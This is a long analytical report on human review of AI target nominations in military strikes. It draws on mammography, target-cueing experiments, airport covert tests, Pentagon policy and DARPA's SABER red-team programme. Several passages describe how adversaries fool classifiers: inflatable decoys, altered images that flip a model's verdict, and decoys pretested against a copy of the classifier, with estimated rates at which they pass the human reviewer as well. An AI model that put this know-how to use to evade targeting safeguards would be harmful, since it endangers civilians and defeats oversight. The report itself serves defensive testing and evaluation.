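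Where a wrong strike could kill civilians, it makes sense to let either reviewer veto a strike, even though some real launchers will get away. For an isolated launcher in an empty field, arbitrating disagreements wastes fewer opportunities to hit real launchers.

### Whether hiding the first verdict helps

About two thirds of the women in Cooper and colleagues' data had a second reader who could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall the woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. Some apparently went along with the first reader, so doubtful recalls never reached arbitration. When the first reader had cleared the woman, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

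For targeting, the English data suggest that seeing a first reviewer's refusal (the equivalent of a recall) would make the second reviewer more likely to refuse. The data contain no evidence that seeing an approval would make the second reviewer more likely to approve, but it would be risky to rely on this. Readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns little from a first reader's clearance, whereas a respected colleague's approval of a doubtful launcher might strongly influence the second reviewer.

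It is not clear that hiding the first reader's verdict from the second increases the number of cancers found. Detection rates in England were similar whether or not the second reader could see it. But first readers recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blind, even though first readers never see another reader's verdict, so the centres also differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison, in a programme without arbitration, where blind double reading caught 83% of cancers and open double reading caught 76%. The evidence for blind second review is therefore mixed, but hiding a verdict takes almost no effort, so a targeting unit has little reason not to do it.

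### Letting software decide who gets two readers

Double reading takes many radiologists, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes a global shortage of them. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a way to use fewer. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers chose 10 as the cutoff because cancer becomes much more common at that score. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

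*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The AI group had only about 8,200 more readings than women, so at most about 15% of the women had a second reading. Radiologists still found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

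Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial established that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a statistically significant difference.

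These impressive results show that giving everyone a second reader is not always the best use of readers' time. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing who got two readers, because the highlighting may also have helped. The trial also used only one AI system, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

### An opponent who can steer the score

Nobody in Sweden was trying to lower the scores of women with cancer. In targeting, an opponent would be trying to do the equivalent.

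The simplest way to copy MASAI would be to set the number of reviewers by the classifier's confidence. If the software labeled an object a launcher with 60% confidence, two reviewers would check it, and at 97% only one would. An inflatable decoy good enough to reach 97% would then get a single reviewer, so the decoys that most need a second reviewer would be the least likely to get one.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, show how easily such a score can be changed. They trained software to alter mammograms by adding or removing signs of cancer. A diagnostic model, not the one in MASAI, had correctly recognised cancer in 44 of the test images, but it classified 42 of those as negative after they were altered. Under a rule like MASAI's, only one radiologist might have read each of those 42. Five radiologists who were asked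 to pick out altered images from a mix of altered and unaltered ones recognised between 29% and 71% of them. Changing a mammogram this way requires access to the image file, whereas an opponent can put a balloon in front of a drone without hacking anything.

A unit without enough reviewers to check every nomination twice therefore needs to choose which ones get a second reviewer by a method the opponent cannot influence. A random draw meets this requirement but offers little protection on its own. In the example with *r* at 0.5, giving a random fifth of nominations a second reviewer with the power to refuse would raise the overall catch rate only from 80% to 81.6%. The draw is more useful for measuring how often second reviewers refuse nominations that first reviewers approved.

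Requiring two reviewers whenever a strike might harm civilians would protect more people. The unit could judge that risk from its own maps and estimates instead of the classifier's score. An opponent could still affect which targets get two reviewers by placing a decoy near houses, but that decoy would then be certain to get a second review. The main danger is that many such decoys at once would overload the second reviewers.

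Low confidence scores could still be used to add a second review to nominations that would not otherwise get one, as long as high scores never cancel a review that the other rules require.

### Keeping the two judgements independent

It would be better for both reviewers to review every nomination at the same time, each from an ordinary queue, than for the second to review only those the first has approved. A unit might send the second reviewer only approved nominations to save work, since a refusal already stops the strike, but the second reviewer would then know the first verdict from receiving the nomination, even if the screen hid it. In the example above, the first reviewer approves 83 of 100 nominations, so this would save only 17% of the second reviewer's work. If second reviews cover only some nominations, neither reviewer should know which ones, because a reviewer who can't tell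 whether a colleague is also looking has less reason to relax.

Hiding verdicts does not prevent errors that come from the evidence itself. In 2003 two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile, so their agreement gave no protection. Two analysts who watch the same grainy clip can likewise make the same mistake. Where possible, the unit should give the second analyst different evidence, such as a thermal image, a radar picture or footage from an hour earlier. Earlier footage may be the best choice, since some inflatable launchers also imitate the heat and radar signature of the real vehicle.

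The two analysts also share the machine's label. If both see a yellow box marked "rocket launcher" before they form an opinion, the box can mislead both. Showing them the raw imagery first remedies this.

Each reviewer also needs to be accountable for their own verdict. In Cymek's experiments, expecting individual feedback restored the pair's advantage. The software should record both verdicts under the reviewers' names before either sees the other's, and injected test targets can provide the feedback. Joint approval with one signature would recreate the conditions in which paired monitors did no better than a single monitor.

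A second machine could act as one of the reviewers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI acted as an additional reader and the radiologists did not see its results. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to the joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. A targeting unit could similarly add a classifier that uses a different sensor and can send a nomination to discussion but never clear one. An opponent would then have to fool both classifiers to avoid the discussion, which is harder if they learned from different kinds of data.

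### What a second reviewer costs

Two reviewers working at the same time add almost no delay when they agree, but they double the labour. At two minutes per review, 100 nominations take another 200 minutes of reviewer time. The unit in the earlier example, which needed six reviewers to handle two nominations a minute, would need 12. Having the second reviewer start only after the first has finished takes the same labour but delays every strike by another two minutes.

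Arbitration adds less work. With *r* at 0.5, the two reviewers in the example disagree about roughly 10 of the 100 nominations. If a third person spends three minutes on each, arbitration takes another half hour and delays only the disputed strikes.

The unit could instead use the six extra people to give every reviewer four minutes per nomination. If two people looking at the same picture usually miss the same things, the second adds little, and the first might catch more by spending the two extra minutes searching earlier footage. A second person who examines that footage independently provides both a second judgment and the additional evidence, for about the same labour.

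No experiment has compared these options for targeting, so a unit would have to plant decoys and try both. It should count the decoys the pair catches together and those each reviewer catches alone. If second reviewers refuse almost nothing that first reviewers approve, the first reviewers may be very good, or both may be missing the same decoys. The unit can find out which only by using items with known answers.

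## Boxes on the image: experiments with target cueing and raw imagery

Showing reviewers the raw imagery before the machine's boxes slows them down, which is a problem when they have a long queue.

Overlays help people find marked objects faster, but they also make people notice less of what the software left unmarked, which psychologists call *attentional tunnelling*. Most experiments on overlays measure these two effects. They provide less evidence on whether a person who has found the marked object will doubt that it is a real target, which is the most important question when the object is a decoy.

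### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured both effects for the US Army. Sixteen people, half of them Army personnel, sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, normally one to a scene. The cues were always accurate: an arrow pointed towards the target, and a lock-on symbol appeared once it came into view. Tanks were always cued, mines were cued half the time, and soldiers were never cued.

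One scene in ten also contained a nuclear device, close to a tank or a soldier. The device never had a cue, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and the researchers had told everyone that reporting it took precedence.

Cues made people much faster at finding mines, and nearly everyone found the tanks and soldiers. But people found the nuclear device only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier.

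Part of this gap may come from people searching less of the scene when an arrow marked the target. Each scene ended after one report, so people who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it had no further chance to see the device. Those looking for an unmarked soldier had to search more widely, and some presumably saw the device while doing so. The cue might cause fewer misses for an analyst who can keep looking after judging a nomination. The tank and the soldier also differed in more than the cue, so the 19-point gap is only a rough measure of the cue's effect.

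Russian forces created almost the same scene when they left the dummy launcher visible near better-concealed weapons. If software draws a box around the dummy, the analyst looks there first and may never notice the gun under netting nearby. The analyst could just as easily overlook a civilian vehicle parked near a marked launcher, which could be a worse mistake.

The position of the symbols mattered too. In one version they moved with the terrain, so the lock-on symbol sat over the tank itself, while in the other they stayed at a fixed place on the display. The first version made people somewhat better at noticing the device near a soldier, but less accurate at telling friendly targets from enemy ones, which they did by checking which way the target faced. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a symbol over a target could hide identifying marks. On an inflatable launcher those marks might be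 a seam or a sagging barrel, so a box should leave a clear margin around the object.

### More reliable cues, more tunnelling

In a follow-up by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with expected targets but drew less attention away from unexpected ones. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports the same pattern, with people finding more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable.

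The more accurate a classifier is, therefore, the more reason its users have to look only at what it marks, and the less likely they are to notice what it missed. Degrading the classifier to keep people alert would make no sense, but a unit that installs a better one should not assume that its analysts will search the rest of the picture as carefully as before.

In the 2001 experiment, more realistic imagery made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable, so it did not solve the problem.

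Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (2021) that some types of model error harmed people's visual searches more than others, and that the size of the harm depended on the model's overall accuracy. A unit would therefore have to test its reviewers with the errors its own classifier makes.

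### Boxes on radar images of a missile launcher

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a 1997 US Air Force test of cueing software that was often wrong. The test used images that an F-15 had recorded over a range in Florida. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected while the aircraft moves. Every image contained a real Scud missile launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. At a resolution of 4 feet, the 13-metre launcher was only about 10 pixels long.

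Twelve volunteers, none with operational radar experience, saw 180 images with four white boxes on each and the same 180 without boxes. They had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They could choose something outside the boxes and could switch the boxes off at any time.

Overall, people found the launcher 79% of the time, in about five and a half seconds, with or without the boxes. But the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4. See and colleagues counted this as a benefit, since operators need to trust their own decisions. In target review it looks more like a danger, because people became surer without becoming more accurate.

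The results varied with what the software had marked:

| What the four boxes marked | Launcher found | Average time | Confidence (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 seconds | 4.1 |
| No vehicles, only background | 71% | 8.3 seconds | 3.9 |
| The launcher, the truck and two patches of background | 80% | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles and one patch of background | 88% | 4.2 seconds | 4.7 |

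See and colleagues concluded that showing people only false boxes is worse than showing them none. That may be right, but the comparison uses different sets of images. The first row averages all 180 images, while each of the others covers a different 60. The software may have missed the vehicles in images where their radar echoes were faint, and people would probably have found those images harder without boxes too. On open ground, people found the launcher every time, even when all four boxes were wrong. The overall comparison is more trustworthy because it uses the same images for both conditions.

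The most worrying result comes from the site with scattered trees and bushes. When the software had boxed both the launcher and the similar truck, people picked the launcher only 53% of the time, yet their confidence averaged 4.3 out of 6. Without boxes, they picked it 63% of the time, with an average confidence of 3.1. The boxed and unboxed images differ here as well, but 4.3 is too high for people who were right only about half the time. Boxes on both vehicles could not help people choose between them, but they seem to have made people more confident in their choice. A classifier that marks both a real M270 and an inflatable copy would put an analyst in the same position.

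False boxes do less damage when there are few of them. See and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Jauer and colleagues in which people designated the right target 67% of the time without cues. With software cues, they did so 93% of the time when there were no false cues, 90% when there was one per image, and 67% when there were three.

Every image in the 1997 experiment contained a launcher, so it was never correct to answer that there was none. A reviewer facing a decoy has to be able to give that answer.

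### Whether people can spot a look-alike unaided

The same laboratory's next experiment allowed it. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), 10 operators viewed simulated radar images without any boxes. Most were airmen who had served as pilots, navigators or weapons officers. Some images contained the launcher, either alone or with up to three look-alikes. Others contained only a look-alike, or no vehicle at all. Each operator judged 1,560 images, saying whether the launcher was there and, if so, clicking on it.

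The operators found 93% of the launchers, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. When they reported a launcher in an image that contained one, they clicked on a look-alike only 0.5% of the time. They took an average of 3.2 seconds to correctly find a launcher and 4.1 seconds to correctly decide that there was none. Extra look-alikes slowed them down but did not cause more errors.

This result is less reassuring because the look-alike was a poor match for the launcher. It was the M-548, a tracked cargo carrier less than half as long as the wheeled launcher. The machine gun on its cab also left a distinctive "tail" in the radar image. See and colleagues suggest that it was "not particularly confusing". The operators did worst when the launcher pointed straight towards or away from the radar, which made the differences in length and shape harder to see. Someone building a decoy would match the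 launcher on the features that gave the M-548 away.

Developers of target-recognition software had been using the M-548 as a look-alike to test their algorithms, but experienced people found it easy to identify. See and colleagues did not run an algorithm on the same images, so the experiment cannot show how many machine errors the operators would have corrected. It is plausible, though, that people would catch some of them if they looked at the vehicle before accepting a label.

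People do much worse when vehicles look more alike. See and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which O'Kane, Biederman and colleagues showed 18 tank gunners infrared images of 15 Russian and American military vehicles. When the gunners named a specific vehicle, they were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had counted the visible differences between each pair of vehicles, such as whether they had wheels or tracks, a gun, or a cargo bed. The gunners confused a pair more often when it had fewer differences, with a correlation of −0.88.

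A full-size inflatable copy has the same visible parts as the real vehicle, so reviewers must rely on finer details or the surroundings, and both are easier to miss in a four-second look.

### Boxes or soft highlights

A softer marking might grab less attention than a hard-edged box. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) compared the two with 40 male soldiers who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. A figure in camouflage walked towards them among civilians, and they had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy, while also reporting any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In one round a yellow box surrounded the approaching figure, in another he had a soft yellow glow, and in a third he had no marking. Some civilians were wrongly marked, as might happen with real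 software.

The markings made little difference. Error rates were similar in all three rounds, and soldiers reported the civilian in the window nearly 88% of the time overall. With the box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres instead of about 27.

The glow was the least popular. Soldiers rated their frustration at 45 out of 100 with it, compared with 36 with no marking. Several complained of eye discomfort, which the researchers think came from a flicker in how the glow was drawn. The glow may also have caused tunnelling. With it, soldiers reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at a set time, but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the approaching figure.

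These results do not refute the earlier ones. The approaching figure could come from only four places, so soldiers needed little help finding him. The civilian moved in the window and appeared in roughly 80% of trials, while the nuclear device was in only 10% of scenes. People probably keep watching for something they see most of the time, whatever the software marks.

Soft highlights may nevertheless suit still images. Gardony and colleagues cite experiments by Kneusel and Mozer (2017) in which people searched images better with soft highlights than with hard ones. They also cite work by Cunningham and colleagues (2017) in which tunnelling decreased when people were shown the software's confidence. In targeting, though, a good decoy would receive a high score, giving the analyst a reason to relax.

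### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

A bigger change would be to show the reviewer the raw picture first, record their judgement, and only then reveal the machine's label, so that the first judgement is independent of the label.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, along with making people ask for the software's suggestion and making them wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

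A study of veterinary radiologists suggests that the gain has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had them read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In signal-detection terms, answering first seems to have made them readier to object without making them better at telling good advice from bad. For targeting, that would mean catching more decoys but also rejecting more real launchers.

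Holbrook and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reason for caution in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. People looked at drone-style images and judged whether each showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to kill. Committing to an answer first did not stop people from reversing it in most cases when the robot disagreed, and these reversals made them substantially less accurate than they had been on their own.

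The West Point cadets and young members of the public who identified aircraft also answered before receiving advice, but they resisted wrong advice much better. This is probably in large part because the aircraft's shape gave them enough information to check the advice. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made their task uncertain, and it is reasonable to defer when you are guessing and believe the adviser is not.

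Judging a blurry clip of a launcher among trees is closer to the uncertain task. A rule that makes reviewers record an opinion but lets them change it with one click would probably fail on the nominations where an independent opinion is most valuable.

The rule needs to make the reviewer's first answer affect whether the nomination can be approved. If the reviewer judges that the picture shows no launcher but the software has labeled one, the software could lock the approve button until the reviewer has found new evidence in earlier footage. Alternatively, the nomination could go to a second reviewer, who would see neither the first answer nor the label. The first reviewer could still change their mind, but only because of evidence about the object, not because of the software's label.

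Hiding the software's label does very little if the queue contains only pictures the software has marked, because reviewers can infer the label from a picture's presence in the queue. The unit could prevent this by mixing in unmarked pictures. The best source for these is ground where real weapons might be hidden, such as the area around a known decoy. Reviewers would then search for hidden launchers while giving unbiased answers about the marked pictures.

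The reviewer also needs to know which object to judge. The software can centre the picture on it without drawing a box or naming it. The frame should stay wide, because a tight crop would cut out the ground where the vehicle's tracks ought to be.

### What the raw picture has to contain

Raw imagery helps only if the deception is visible in it. It helps most against a painted pattern that fools only the classifier, and least against a false radar track, which may come with no picture.

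Physical decoys fall in between, and in many cases whether a reviewer can spot one depends on the image's resolution. In the Air Force's 1997 radar images, a pixel covered about 1.2 metres of ground. The maker of the inflatable Leopard 2 claims visible detail down to 0.2 metres, which is a sixth of a pixel. Nobody could find a seam or a wooden missile in such an image, however long they looked. Drone video from low altitude is much sharper, but a good decoy may fool a reviewer there too.

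A unit can test in advance which decoys its reviewers can detect. It could put its own decoys next to real vehicles, film both with its own sensors from the usual heights, and give its best analysts as much time as they want to tell them apart. If they can do so only when the drone flies below 500 metres, reviewing footage from 1,500 metres does not protect against that decoy. The unit should then require a closer pass or a different sensor before anyone approves a target that could be that decoy.

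### Searching the unmarked part of the scene

Finding a hidden target means searching ground that the software left unmarked, which takes far longer than checking a marked object.

The 1997 experiment gives a rough idea of how long a search without boxes would take. Each image covered a square about 600 metres across, and without boxes people took an average of 3.2 seconds to find the launcher on open ground and 8.4 seconds among scattered trees. At those rates, one person could search 100 square kilometres in about 14 minutes on open ground and 38 minutes among trees. These figures are optimistic, because the volunteers knew that every image contained a launcher and could stop once they had found it. Even so, among trees they picked the wrong spot 37% of the time. In a real search nearly every image would be empty, so people would have to look at all of it, and the prevalence effect would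 make them miss more. Sharper imagery also adds detail to search.

Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely the ground is to hide something. Suppose an analyst spends 10 seconds on each image and would spot half the hidden guns. The other numbers are also invented:

| Where the analyst searches | Chance of a hidden gun | Time per gun found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 images around a dummy launcher | 30% that one of the 20 contains a gun | 22 minutes |
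| Images picked at random | 1 in 10,000 for each image | 56 hours |

Searching around the dummy takes 200 seconds and finds a gun 15% of the time, which averages about 1,330 seconds per gun found. A random search is far less efficient. Other good places to look are the area from which artillery has just fired and the kind of woodland where the unit has found launchers before.

The area around an approved target also deserves a full search, because it is small and the strike could kill a family or ambulance crew there that the system hasn't boxed. Someone should search it with the boxes off, since the box on the target draws attention away from them.

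An opponent can exploit the habit of searching around dummies by placing the dummies far from real targets, so the unit should occasionally check whether these searches still find any.

### The cost in time

Judging the raw picture first adds little time when the reviewer agrees with the machine. The operators in the 1998 experiment needed about four seconds for a yes-or-no answer, but 10 seconds is a safer allowance for a difficult clip. At that rate, with 25 unmarked pictures mixed into every 100 nominations, the first judgements would take about 21 minutes, compared with 200 minutes for the ordinary two-minute reviews.

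Disagreements add more time. In a batch with 10 decoys and 90 genuine targets, a reviewer who doubts 70% of the decoys and 10% of the genuine targets would disagree with the machine about 16 nominations. Watching three extra minutes of footage for each adds 48 minutes, which brings the total added time to 69 minutes, or about a third more work per 100 nominations. Most of that time goes to the nominations the reviewer doubts, which is where a unit should want to spend it.

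The main display designs compare as follows:

| Display | Likely effect on the reviewer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Box and label from the start | Finds the object fastest, but notices less around it and may accept the label | None |
| Box that the reviewer can switch off | Can check for hidden details, but may not bother | A few seconds when used |
| Soft highlight | Little proven benefit in moving scenes, perhaps more in still images | None |
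| No marking at all | Judges without the machine's influence, but has to find the object unaided | Seconds on open ground, much more in clutter |
| Raw picture first, label afterwards | Relies less on the label, but may also refuse more genuine targets | About 10 seconds, plus time for disagreements |

For nominations that can wait a few minutes, showing the raw picture first seems best, as long as a disagreement leads to a search for new evidence. A crew that may be under missile attack has no time to look twice and will need the box from the start.

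None of these experiments used an opponent's best decoys, and the radar studies used software far weaker than today's. A unit could settle much of the uncertainty by planting the same decoys in two versions of its queue, one that shows the box from the start and one that shows the raw picture first. It would then count the decoys caught and the real launchers rejected in each version.

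## Covert tests and red-team exercises: scoring person and machine together

Planting decoys in the queue tests only the reviewer. It cannot show whether a drone would have filmed the decoy clearly, whether the classifier would have marked it, or whether a refusal would have reached the people with the missiles. Testing those steps requires putting a physical decoy in a field and following it through the whole system. Airports run a similar kind of test when they send real prohibited items through security unannounced. Militaries hold red-team exercises, in which one team plays the opponent.

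### Undercover at American checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, whose inspector general (an internal watchdog) tests checkpoints by sending people through with hidden items. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016), the inspector general at the time, counted eight such audits since 2004.

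The 2015 audit resembles target review more than most airport tests do, because it covered both a machine that flags suspicious things and the people who act on those flags. American body scanners use automated target recognition software, which shows officers where to search by highlighting a spot on a generic outline of a body. If the software highlights nothing, the passenger usually walks on, much as a launcher that the classifier misses never reaches a reviewer.

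Roth told Congress that September that the detailed results are secret. In public he called them "disappointing and troubling". According to The Washington Times (2015), investigators tested eight airports and blamed the failures on faulty equipment, staff mistakes and the agency's procedures. Roth said whole layers of security were missing. Techdirt's *TSA* repeats an unofficial press figure that testers got through 96% of the time. The figure circulated before the final report, so the two may not cover exactly the same tests. Techdirt also quotes Roth as saying the testers had no special knowledge or training, so a skilled opponent should do at least as well.

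The TSA's acting director lost his job. Roth (2015) described the department's response as swift and said Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, summoned the TSA's senior leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary results. Johnson publicly ordered revised procedures, more training and new tests of the scanners. The TSA's own covert tests had already produced results similar to the inspector general's, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

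The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017 and still found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures. That report is secret too, but a source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80%, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. If both press figures are right, checkpoints went from catching 4% of the testers to about 20%, but nobody outside the government can check whether the tests were equally hard.

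Screeners do better in some covert tests. At the European airport where TIP scores predicted covert-test results, they caught 79% of the real items. Those tests involved items in bags, though, while the 2015 American audit also involved body scanners.

### What planted images cannot find

A planted image always reaches the screener's display, so it cannot expose a scanner that produces no usable image or a rule that sends some passengers around the scanner. The test also ends before the bag search, so it cannot expose a bad handover, such as a colleague searching the wrong bag after the screener spots the weapon.

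The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had problems of this kind. If instructors had planted false tracks on its console, they might have learned that the crew trusted the software too much, but not that nobody had loaded the second identification code or that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. An exercise with a real aircraft and the battery as deployed in the desert could have revealed both problems.

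Analysts in a targeting unit might never open the earlier footage because it takes ten minutes to load. Or a reviewer might reject an inflatable launcher but record the refusal only in the unit's own log. A neighbouring unit might then receive the same coordinates from another drone and approve them because it never saw the refusal. The first unit's catch rate would look perfect even though a missile hit the decoy. Tests should therefore record whether anyone ordered a strike on the decoy, as well as what each person and program decided along the way.

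### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The previous version required testing to "ensure" this, and Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called the new wording a softer requirement.

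The directive's definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as well as decoys and spoofing, so a strike on an inflatable launcher would count as a failure whether the software or the reviewer was more to blame. The directive also makes clear that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets, so a reviewer who refuses everything would not solve the problem.

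The directive is weaker on testing the reviewer, because it sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to measure how often operators reject targets when the software is wrong. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface, training and procedures have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgement. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous, do not need this review. They still need realistic testing, and the armed services must certify that their operators have been trained.

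Software like Maven may not fall under the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive does cover a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator, because that weapon is semi-autonomous. A platform that recommends targets and sends orders to separate weapons is harder to classify, and it is also where an analyst is likely to see a target recommended because of deception.

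The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The directive already uses that phrase, which does not specify anything testers could measure.

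DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona about the revision. Gallego (2026) asks how the new version will prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations. He also warns that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents, in the hope that a host country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

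The opponent's aim here would be to make the software label something friendly or civilian as a target, rather than to draw a missile onto a balloon. A test that used only inflatable launchers would miss this. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a 2026 commentary in Just Security, reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement to check that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. It proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Such tests would score only the machine, but once testers have staged the scene, they could also ask a reviewer to judge it with very little extra effort.

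Requirements also matter only if programmes follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

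### Programmes that attack military AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is building a red team to attack the kind of AI that armies use in the field. Researchers have mostly tried such attacks in simulations or controlled physical conditions, so the risks in real operations "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*. The programme, known as SABER, is meant to produce both the team and a method for testing fielded systems. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian has said that nobody has a well-developed way to do this testing, and that researchers have not fully explored how an opponent might combine different kinds of attack. In February 2026 the electronics company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE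 Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

The systems under attack are a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor, and it will receive different amounts of information about the systems so that DARPA can see how much inside knowledge helps. These tests should help estimate how often a deception fools a machine. There is little sign that SABER will also measure how often a reviewer catches the deceptions that fool the machine, and DARPA does not appear to have published a combined score.

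No military appears to have published an exercise with decoys that scored analysts and software together. The US Air Force's radar experiments in the 1990s came fairly close. One used real cueing software but had no images that contained a look-alike but no real target. Another included such images but used no software.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues' altered mammograms allow a very rough combined score. Multiplying the software's error rate on them (95%) by the individual radiologists' error rates (29% to 71%) suggests that between 28% and 68% of the alterations would get past both. This assumes that the images that fooled the software were no harder for people than the others. The radiologists also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike a busy analyst.

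### How to score the pair

To work out what share of deceptions pass, a unit has to measure its reviewers on the deceptions that fooled the machine.

Suppose a unit stages 100 decoys and 100 genuine launchers on a range:

| | Decoys | Genuine launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 100 | 100 |
| Nominated by the software | 40 | 90 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 20 | 9 |
| Approved for a strike | 20 | 81 |

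The software mistakes 40% of the decoys for real targets and reviewers catch half of those errors, so 20% of the decoys pass. Now suppose the same reviewers catch 90% of the software's errors in everyday work, where most errors are things like a bus labelled as a launcher. A planner who used the 90% figure would predict that 4% of decoys would pass (40% × 10%), when the true share is five times as high.

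The right-hand column shows that reviewers refused 10% of the genuine launchers they saw. If they do the same in everyday work, their sensitivity (*d′*) is about 2.6 for ordinary errors and 1.3 for the decoys. The reviewers are worse at telling decoys from launchers than at catching ordinary errors, and encouraging them to object more often would not fix that.

The 20% also depends on what the red team knows. An opponent with a copy of the classifier could test every decoy on it first and deploy only those that fool it. Nearly every deployed decoy would then fool the software, and if reviewers still caught half, about 50% would pass. Testers should therefore report the red team's level of access with the combined score. DARPA plans to vary that access in SABER.

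Averages can hide another weakness. Say that 60 of the 100 decoys were crude and 40 were good:

| | Staged | Fooled the software | Caught by reviewers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude decoys | 60 | 16 | 13 | 3 (5%) |
| Good decoys | 40 | 24 | 7 | 17 (43%) |

An opponent who realizes this will stop making crude decoys, and the share of decoys that pass will more than double even though the software and reviewers stay the same. The unit should report the rate for each type of decoy and plan for the worst one. With so few trials of each type, the highest rate may be partly due to chance, so the unit should run a second set of trials on that type.

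The same table shows why catch rate alone is a poor measure of reviewers. If engineers improved the classifier until it rejected every crude decoy, the reviewers would see only the good ones, and their catch rate would fall from 50% to 29%. They would look worse, even though the share of decoys getting past both the classifier and the reviewers would fall from 20% to 17%.

Hidden launchers that the software never nominates should be counted separately from the decoy score, because the two problems need different remedies.

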